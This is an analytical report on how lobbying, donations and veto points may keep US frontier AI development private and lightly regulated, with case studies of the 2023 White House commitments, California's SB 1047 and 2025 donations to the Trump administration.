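# The political power of the AI industry and the survival of private AI development in the United States

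## The argument that industry power keeps frontier AI private

The companies that train the most capable AI models are usually called frontier developers, and in the United States they are private. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They own their models, raise their own money and largely decide for themselves when a new system is ready for release. Few binding federal rules apply to them. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), an essay in the Cairo Review, reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary channel for developers to show a model to the government up to 30 days before release, and that the order rejects licensing.

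Two other arrangements have serious advocates. Congress could regulate AI developers strictly, for instance by requiring a licence to train or release a powerful model. Or the state could nationalize the developers by taking ownership or direct command of them (a minority stake without control would not count). Neither had happened by December 2026.

One explanation for why frontier AI remains private is the companies' political power. They lobby, they spend on elections, their staff move in and out of government, and the president listens to their executives. On this account, that power protects private development from both people who want tougher rules and people who want a state takeover. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because a company may get the policy it wants for reasons that have nothing to do with the company.

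### The stabilizer argument in steps

The argument starts from the premise that AI companies want private ownership and light rules. They are nearly unanimous about ownership, since founders, employees and investors would all stand to lose control of something very valuable if the government took over. They agree less about rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warned in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) against treating the industry as a single actor, because its members want different and sometimes opposing things. A company that makes safety part of its brand may welcome a testing requirement that a rival would spend millions to defeat.

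The industry's means of influence are money, expertise and access. Wei and colleagues sort the channels of influence by how they affect officials. Companies engage officials in person, by testifying and lobbying. They shape officials' incentives through donations and through the revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the government bodies that deal with it. They also shape what officials know and which problems officials think about. They benefit from what the literature calls cultural capture, in which officials share the industry's background or look up to its leaders. Companies can also influence officials indirectly, through academics, think tanks and the press.

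American lawmaking also has many veto points, stages at which opponents can stop a bill. A federal bill normally has to clear a committee and a floor vote in the House, a committee in the Senate, and a 60-vote threshold to end debate there. The two chambers must then agree on one text, and the president must sign it. As an illustration, if a bill had a 70 percent chance at each of these six stages and the stages were independent, it would become law about 12 percent of the time. A supporter who guaranteed success at one stage would raise that chance to about 17 percent, while an opponent who blocked the bill at one stage would reduce it to zero. Real stages are not independent and nobody knows the true odds, but blocking a bill is still much easier than passing one.

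Together, these factors keep the present arrangement in place. The companies can keep AI development private without persuading the country that this is wise, as long as they have a few well-placed allies each time someone proposes a change. The economist Mancur Olson's 1965 work on collective action strengthens the argument. He argued that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more readily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies this to technology companies.

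Veto points help the AI industry block new federal laws, but they make it harder to pass the ones it wants. Developers who seek federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, must get their bill through the same six stages as their critics. Federal veto points also do not stop state legislatures from writing their own AI laws.

### Forecasts of a takeover and the case against them

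Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that private development will not last. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, soon after AGI.

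Aschenbrenner's reasons concern national security more than economics. He thinks no startup can keep its models from Chinese intelligence, and that a weapon this important needs a military chain of command rather than a chief executive. He also expects AI to speed up its own development over a period of months, too fast for ordinary rulemaking to keep up. His example of how quickly politics can change is early 2020, when New York's mayor was still telling people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. Corporate lobbying hardly figures in his forecast, and he dismisses almost all other politicking over AI as "a sideshow". If he is right, industry power will keep frontier AI private only until the first serious scare.

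Aschenbrenner's prediction is looser than his critics sometimes allow. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), reads him as calling for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. But Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not involve literal nationalization, and that the labs might merge more or less voluntarily or deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Boeing is a private company, so if OpenAI came to resemble it, part of his forecast would come true while frontier AI stayed in private hands.

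Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics and technology, accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises about AI but rejects his conclusion. In *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* (2024), he compares AI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electric power, but no government kept the methods of generating it secret, because the secret part of a weapon lies in the last few steps of production. He sees the same pattern in steel, explosives and computing. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and he doubts that AI resembles them, because a model needs context and tools before it has any military use, and the state can guard those without owning the industry that supplies the models.

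A commenter on Tabarrok's essay replied that advanced AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point in the enormous computing clusters that train it, so a thief who copies a finished model skips the hard part. That reply looks stronger since Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, as the Cairo Review essayist recounts. If a model's own maker considers it too dangerous to sell freely, it seems less like electricity than Tabarrok supposed.

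Deric Cheng of Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, gives different reasons in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). American policymakers have favoured private competition since the 1980s and credit it with the country's lead in AI. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars when he wrote. Their AI labs are so closely tied to the rest of the business that taking only the lab would wreck the company's plans and provoke "massive legal and political resistance". He also thinks the government can get what it needs without ownership. He lists thirteen sets of policy levers, including oversight of daily operations, limits on customers, rules on the use of computing power, and shareholdings, and expects officials to use them one after another as their worries grow.

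A reader of that essay pointed out that the obstacles on Cheng's list apply to a government that regards AI as a normal technology. A government afraid of superintelligence would find a way around compensation claims and shareholder lawsuits, much as governments do in wartime. Cheng replied that policymakers could well need time to become that alarmed, and that if they took, say, three to five years, he would expect them to use some of the levers on his list in the meantime.

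Later forecasts mostly agree with Cheng. The Cairo Review essay expects the labs to stay private but operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, and says a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution. It expects the government to begin with mandatory reporting, then set conditions on training and release, and then move to classified work and priority access for the state. The government would seize the labs only if these measures failed or a crisis intervened. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also thinks seizure unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls, and that in this sense it has begun.

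Executives disagree about how likely nationalization is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it not "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* (2026), though he added that a government project might have been the better way to build AGI. Around the same time, Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that destroys office jobs while snubbing the military is inviting nationalization. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Karp was saying "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize".

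These forecasts support the stabilizer argument less than they seem to. Tabarrok expects private development to last because the state has no need to own the industry, and lobbying plays no part in his reasoning. Cheng mentions political resistance as one obstacle among several. The Cairo Review essayist emphasizes legal difficulty and how deeply the labs are embedded in cloud contracts, chip orders and energy deals. One can be confident that the companies will stay private and still think that their political spending has little to do with it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for private development but does not predict that it will survive. He proposes that corporations with shareholders around the world develop AGI within a framework that governments define.

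### Why Congress and the president pose different threats

Strict regulation normally needs a statute, because a federal agency can bind companies only where Congress has given it the power. No statute gives any agency general authority to license frontier models. A bill can be blocked at several points before it becomes law, so an industry with enough allies in Congress can expect to stop most bills it dislikes.

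The government could take control of AI development without a new act of Congress, because existing laws already give presidents broad powers. The most discussed is the Defense Production Act of 1950, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out how far it might extend. The president can compel companies to accept contracts that the national defence requires, and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president who directed the necessary computing power to a government project might leave everyone else without enough to train a frontier model. That would be close to nationalization in practice, even though the government had not bought or seized any shares.

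Presidents have already used or threatened to use such powers against AI developers without waiting for a new law. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Act to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to invoke it to change Anthropic's terms of service, and then designated the company a supply chain risk, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Four months later the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

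Executive power also has limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the nation's steel mills, which he had seized during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution requires compensation for property the government takes. But lawsuits are slow, and a company whose product is out of date within months can lose a great deal while it waits for a judgment.

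Influence over legislators protects AI developers much better against regulation than against the executive. Veto points can even work against the companies, because Congress must normally pass a new statute to take back a power that a president is using, and the president can veto it. (The Defense Production Act is a partial exception, since most of it lapses unless Congress renews it.) For protection from the executive, developers have to rely on the courts or on good relations with the president and a few senior officials, and a president can withdraw goodwill quickly. When a firm's treatment depends on its standing with the president rather than on general rules, this is presidential dependence. It differs from arm's-length regulation, in which officials independent of the firms apply public rules to privately owned companies that run themselves.

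### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics of the industry often go further and call American AI policy captured, a term from economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line that Dickinson quotes. Stigler had in mind industries that want more regulation, because a licence or a price rule keeps competitors out. In a 2006 survey, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense of capture, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them, from a broad one that covers any way in which special interests affect state intervention. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), use a stricter definition, in which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation from the public interest towards its own.

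Drawing on this literature, Wei and colleagues defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that results from industry influence exerted through particular mechanisms. By this definition, a bad policy that no company sought is a different kind of failure, and an industry that persuades officials to adopt a good policy has influenced them without capturing them. Regulators of a technical field need to hear from the people who build the technology.

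Capture can take two forms with opposite results. Entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, produces strict rules that established firms can afford to follow and rivals cannot, while weak-rule capture leaves rules absent, diluted or unenforced. Wei and colleagues observe that most people who talk about capture in AI mean only Stigler's version, and that some of those who allege it are companies that stand to gain from the accusation. For example, a developer of freely downloadable models has an incentive to describe a rival's support for licensing as capture.

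The two forms of capture together can make any policy look like proof of it, since strict rules can be read as the big firms shutting out competitors and weak rules as the big firms escaping control. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof avoids this problem. It requires anyone alleging capture to state what the public interest is, in terms open to challenge, and to show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry acted to bring about the shift, with enough force to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

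Every part of this standard is hard to meet for frontier AI. The public interest is hard to identify, since the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The requirement to show a shift suits an agency that has stopped enforcing a rule, but it fits badly when the complaint is that no rule was ever made. The best substitute then is a particular bill, with a known text and known support, that died or was narrowed after companies lobbied on it. Causation is hard to show from lobbying totals, which measure only effort. Better evidence would be an amendment that matches a company's draft, an official who explains why a vote changed, or a similar bill that passed where the industry stayed away. A strict standard will also miss some of the most important influence, because cultural capture and control over what officials know leave few documents.

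### Rival explanations

Four other forces could keep frontier AI private and lightly regulated even without the industry's political power. These forces can operate together, and companies can exploit each of them, so an episode is good evidence for industry power only when the other forces alone would have led to a different result.

Fear of losing an AI race with China is the reason officials cite most readily for not slowing American companies. This view is older than the companies' closeness to Donald Trump. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces much of it to the Biden administration and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Yet fear of China is also Aschenbrenner's main reason for expecting a government project, so by itself it cannot explain why the companies stay private. It can also conflict with the industry's interests. In 2025 Nvidia wanted to sell China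 chips that the government had banned from sale there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and the ban was lifted over the protests of security experts and former officials from Trump's first term, Phenomenal World (2025) reported. Security hawks would have kept the ban, so Nvidia's access to Trump seems to explain the decision better, although Huang did argue that America gains when China depends on American chips.

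Ideology's influence is harder to separate from the industry's. Many officials would believe that government should leave new technology alone even if no AI company had ever hired a lobbyist. Adam Thierer, who argued against state control on free-market grounds in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had published a book against precautionary regulation in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Companies can still gain influence by amplifying writers who already agree with them. But free-market ideology ought to restrain presidents as much as legislators, and the Trump administration took a public stake in the chipmaker Intel. Ideology therefore explains the absence of statutes better than it explains the executive's conduct.

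Gridlock can stop bills even when industry doesn't oppose them. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024, by a count that Dickinson cites, and none became a statute regulating frontier developers. But in the illustration above, 88 of every 100 bills die before any lobbying takes place. Agencies are slow too, and Dickinson describes rulemaking so burdened with procedure that many agencies avoid it altogether. To tell gridlock from industry power, one can compare the bills that companies opposed with those that no company opposed and those the industry wanted. If they all die at the same rate, lobbying explains little.

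The last rival explanation is the state's shortage of people who understand the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that the leading labs know their systems better than regulators do, and that governments may miss dramatic advances as a result. Such a government would struggle to write strict rules even if every company wanted them. It would struggle more to run a lab it had seized, because much of what makes a lab work is its staff's unwritten know-how. The shortage can also become a form of regulatory capture. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar whom Dickinson cites, observes that agencies without their own expertise must turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Officials who rely on company staff as their experts can end up with the companies' view of the problem without any lobbying.

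## 2023–2024: lobbying grows and California's safety bill is vetoed

### How lobbying works

Lobbyists supply much of the expertise that officials without technical staff rely on. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone who contacts federal officials for a client more than once and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Some lobbyists are company employees, and others work for outside firms, known collectively as K Street after the Washington road where many had their offices. Companies and firms above a small spending threshold must file a quarterly report with Congress that lists their lobbyists, the bills and subjects they raised, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and a rounded sum of money. Filers do not have to name the officials their lobbyists met or say whether the company was for or against a bill.

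Most lobbying is routine. Lobbyists follow bills, explain them to staff, suggest wording, find witnesses for hearings and report how other offices are leaning. Congressional offices welcome this help because they are small. A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff, who deal with every subject Congress handles as well as constituents' problems.

The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff built a theory on this fact in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). In their theory, legislators care about more issues than they have time to pursue. A lobbyist gives information and labour to a legislator who already agrees with the client, so that the legislator can do more on the client's issue. The subsidy works like a matching grant, since it has value only if the legislator also puts in effort. The theory predicts that lobbyists will spend most of their time with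 allies and little with opponents. Earlier theories treated lobbying as a trade of money for votes or as persuasion, but spending time this way would be odd if the aim were to change minds.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, a researcher who checks whether lobbied members switched their votes will find little, even when lobbying has mattered. The effect will appear earlier, in which bills have an energetic sponsor and which amendments members receive ready to insert. The expertise lobbyists supply can also tilt an argument. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared the experience to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

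### What research finds about its effect

The largest study of who wins in Washington suggests that money decides less than people assume. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, drew a sample of 98 issues from the interviews, and followed each issue for four years from 1999. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy did not change. The side with more money and staff was only slightly more likely to get its way, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and partly because existing policy already reflected the advantages of powerful groups in earlier contests. If policy stays the same on most issues, the failure of a federal AI bill is by itself weak evidence of OpenAI's or Google's influence.

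In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang measured the effect of lobbying spending more directly. She collected data on the federal energy legislation of the 2007–2008 Congress and energy companies' lobbying on it, then estimated a model in which companies on both sides of a policy choose how much to spend to change its chance of enactment. Spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance, but the policies were worth so much to the companies that the average return was over 130 percent.

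A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. If a licensing law would cost a developer $1 billion, and $2 million of lobbying cuts the law's chance of passing from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, the expected saving is $5 million. That is a good return, even though nobody watching the bill could detect a half-point change. Kang's numbers depend on the assumptions of her model and come from an old industry with settled interests, so they may not carry over to AI. But they explain why companies keep paying for lobbying that seldom decides the outcome, and why its effect on any single bill is usually hard to detect.

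### How much the companies spend

OpenAI began lobbying the federal government in 2023, the year after it released ChatGPT. The table gives federal lobbying totals for three frontier developers. The totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so only part of Meta's total relates to AI.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.26 million | $0.28 million | $19.3 million |
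| 2024 | $1.76 million | $0.72 million | $24.2 million |
| 2025 | just under $3 million | $3.1 million | $26.3 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million | $7.1 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.20 million | $1.97 million | $6.0 million |
| July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | $2.11 million | $5.9 million |

Meta's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The 2025 figures come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* for OpenAI, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) for Anthropic, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* for Meta. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from Munis' *Big Tech is spending $226,000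 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from Quartz (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports Anthropic's and OpenAI's third-quarter filings, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports Meta's.

Meta outspent OpenAI on lobbying by about 74 to 1 in 2023 and by about 4 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. The established companies were already spending heavily, and AI changed their budgets less. Google's spending rose from $12 million in 2023 to $12.1 million in 2024, and Microsoft's from $9 million to $9.5 million. Many organizations outside the technology industry also began lobbying on AI. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 organizations lobbying on AI in 2024, up 41 percent from 458 in 2023.

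Published totals for the same company often disagree. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter. The three companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia follows a definition from the tax code and the other two follow the lobbying law. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not explain why POGO's total is $1.7 million higher than the sum of the filings. Double counting is a likelier cause, because a company that files its own report is supposed to include the fees it pays to outside firms, and those firms report the same fees again.

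The same problem makes it wrong to add company totals to totals for AI alone. The best-known AI-only figure is in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 and nearly $300 million from 2023 to 2025. This figure leaves out companies' own lobbyists and covers filings that match certain keywords, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and the internet of things. When a filing lists AI alongside other subjects, the firm does not have to split its fee, so the full fee counts. If Meta paid a firm $50,000 to lobby on both AI and children's safety, the whole $50,000 would count in both Bloomberg Government's total and Meta's.

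The $130 million includes spending by AI developers' opponents, so it does not measure the developers' power either. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The composers' society ASCAP spent more on registered lobbyists than Anthropic did.

These totals overstate spending on AI in some ways, but they also miss a good deal of influence. They leave out state lobbying and advice that doesn't meet the legal definition of lobbying. For example, Forbes Tate helps the defence company TurbineOne with its AI message but is not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fee. Public relations, funding for academics and most trade-association work do not appear under a company's name, and election spending falls under separate rules. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues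 also described private meetings and salon dinners at which companies made their case.

Lobbying spending can also rise because a company is in trouble. Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million a year later, when it was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the subjects in its filing included defence procurement and supply chain risk. Comparing spending with results that quarter could wrongly suggest that lobbying makes the government hostile.

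Critics tend to credit lobbying for the industry's victories. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, added up $71 million of lobbying by eight technology companies in 2025 and concluded in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* that the spending "paid off". Nvidia fits that conclusion poorly, because most of its registered lobbying came after its first success. It spent $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025, shortly before the administration agreed in July to let it sell its H20 chip to China again. Its spending then tripled to $1.9 million in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

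### Washington asks for promises

In the summer of 2023, the federal government had no law suited to frontier AI and little prospect of passing one, so the White House turned to voluntary commitments. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks with each other and the government, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September.

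The promises had no penalties and no inspector, and each company largely judged for itself whether it had kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored 16 signatories on their public conduct. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores for protecting model weights could understate what companies do, since a company may sensibly keep its security measures quiet, but the public can check this kind of promise only by looking at public conduct.

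The commitments suited the companies, but that is weak evidence that lobbying produced them. A president can get signatures in a few weeks, while a bill can be blocked at many points in Congress, so an administration that wanted quick results had reason to choose promises whatever the companies said. Biden's officials described the commitments as a step towards binding rules, and his executive order that October did add a duty to report safety tests. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried more about the next stage, saying that announcements like these "essentially" set "the agenda for regulation". Lawmakers who start from what companies already do may never ask whether it is enough. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

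Meanwhile, Congress was learning about AI largely from the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses testified for 15 hours, and most represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their testimony shaped how senators understood the technology and made some ways of governing it look infeasible or even anti-American.

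In September 2023 the same subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body that would license developers of powerful models. Sam Altman had suggested a licensing agency when he testified that May. Congress never passed the proposal. Altman's testimony could be read as entry-barrier capture and the proposal's failure as weak-rule capture, but neither shows that company pressure decided the outcome.

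In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, about which channels of industry influence mattered most. None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, control of information in nine, and the social or intellectual status of company leaders and influence through the media in seven each. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel at the time.

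Interviewees said companies told policymakers that regulation would cost America its race with China. One recalled that Senate leader Chuck Schumer's top aide had left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged to support candidates who shared its views on technology, and another interviewee said many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a pledge can influence officials before the firm donates any money.

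Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not think American AI policy was captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Their main fear was that rules would be too weak or never come. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how much it changed policy. There was also little policy to capture when the interviews took place, because hardly any rules existed and the first serious attempt to write binding ones for frontier developers was only beginning.

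### California's SB 1047

That attempt came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, who introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as some costly modifications of them. Wiener aimed it at "critical harms," including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

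The final bill required developers to take reasonable care that their models would not cause or materially enable such harms. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The developer would then have to test the model, publish a redacted version of the plan, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection. If a violation led to serious harm, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for a repeat violation.

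Several of these duties would have given legal force to promises that Google, Meta and OpenAI had made at the White House the year before, and all three companies opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate risks to national security and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, feared liability for what other people did with them. Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups also campaigned against the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt academics and small developers.

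The bill's supporters also came from more than one side of the industry. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the governor to approve it. Each camp accused the other of having a financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. A sister organization of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. He said he would give up his stake in the company.

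Anthropic took a middle position, writing to the legislature in July that it would support the bill if lawmakers changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose careless practices caused catastrophes, rather than enforce detailed rules before any harm occurred. It also opposed the bill's proposed state agency for overseeing frontier models. In August an Assembly committee dropped the agency and removed the attorney general's power to seek fines before harm had occurred or was imminent, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. The committee also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar "reasonable care". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

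The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and both chambers passed the final text comfortably at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to a test based on models' size and cost. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

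### Was it capture?

The evidence of industry influence differs between the amendments and the veto. It is fairly clear that industry requests influenced the amendments. Anthropic asked for particular changes in writing, and the committee made several of them within weeks. Wiener said publicly that the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

It is much less clear whether the amendments hurt the public. They weakened the bill in an important way by letting the state impose fines only after a disaster or on the brink of one, which left it with less power to prevent disasters. A standing agency would also have given California staff who understood the technology. But courts have long experience applying a reasonable-care standard, and a new office might have enforced detailed rules badly. The changes may also have helped the bill pass. Someone who thinks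 the sole purpose of such a law is prevention can reasonably call this weak-rule capture. Others will see a company that wanted a law and helped make it more workable.

Newsom's veto blocked binding rules that elected lawmakers had passed and the largest developers had campaigned against. This served the industry's interest, but no document or statement by Newsom shows that a company's pressure changed his decision. He vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him that year, most of which had nothing to do with AI. He also signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month of the veto, so he didn't oppose all rules for the technology.

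Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly matched the industry's case. Wei and colleagues had found companies urging officials to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, and Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings was similar. But his complaint that the bill ignored smaller models implied wider regulation, which few of its opponents wanted. If he meant it, he had reason to ask lawmakers to extend the bill, since a veto left the large models without the rules too.

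Two of the rival explanations for light regulation fit the veto poorly. Gridlock cannot explain the veto of a bill that cleared the legislature easily, and competition with China was not among the main reasons Newsom gave. California's economic dependence on the industry fits better. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect on AI in the state. A governor whose budget relies on taxes from technology workers and investors has a motive to avoid upsetting their employers even if no lobbyist calls. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires intent and action by the industry, so a governor who acts on that motive alone has not been captured. OpenAI did use the dependence as an argument when it warned that talent might leave, but nobody can tell from the record how much the warning added to Newsom's existing fears.

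SB 1047 is therefore good evidence that companies can shape a bill's text, and moderate evidence that their opposition helped to kill it. Newsom would probably have been less likely to veto the bill if every developer had supported it. Proving capture would require more evidence, and the disagreement among Hinton, Bengio and Li shows that experts could reasonably dispute whether the bill served the public interest.

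OpenAI, Google and Meta could not win over the legislature in their home state, but they needed only the governor's veto to block the bill. Lawmakers could have overridden Newsom with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California's legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980. The victory over SB 1047 was also limited, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law from Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic supported it.

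## 2025: donations, appointments and hiring tie the companies to the administration

When Donald Trump became president in January 2025, he gained the power to cancel Biden's orders on AI, decide which chips Nvidia could sell to China and speed up permits for data centers, all without asking Congress. Over the following year, AI companies gave him money, publicity and staff, and his administration gave them much of what they wanted. Critics call this an exchange, though it is hard to show that a particular payment led to a particular favor.

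### What the companies gave

The gifts began with Trump's inauguration, to which Sam Altman gave $1 million, according to *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on the executive branch. Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each gave the same amount. The inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the record Trump set in 2017. The law sets no limit on such gifts, and they come after the election, so donors are probably buying goodwill.

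Trump then asked companies to help pay for a new White House ballroom. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft all pledged money, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Trump had also sued YouTube, which Google owns, for suspending his account after the Capitol riot of January 2021. YouTube settled in September 2025 for $24.5 million, of which $22 million went to the ballroom. This was a settlement rather than a gift, but Trump, unlike most plaintiffs, could also decide how the government treated the company he was suing.

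The largest payment came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. They each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc. on the same day in September 2025, The Independent reported. MAGA Inc. is Trump's super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that it raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, almost a quarter of which came from the Brockmans. Brockman's largest earlier donation was $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He told WIRED that he gave to shape AI policy and not out of party loyalty, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions*, though this doesn't show whether the donation influenced policy.

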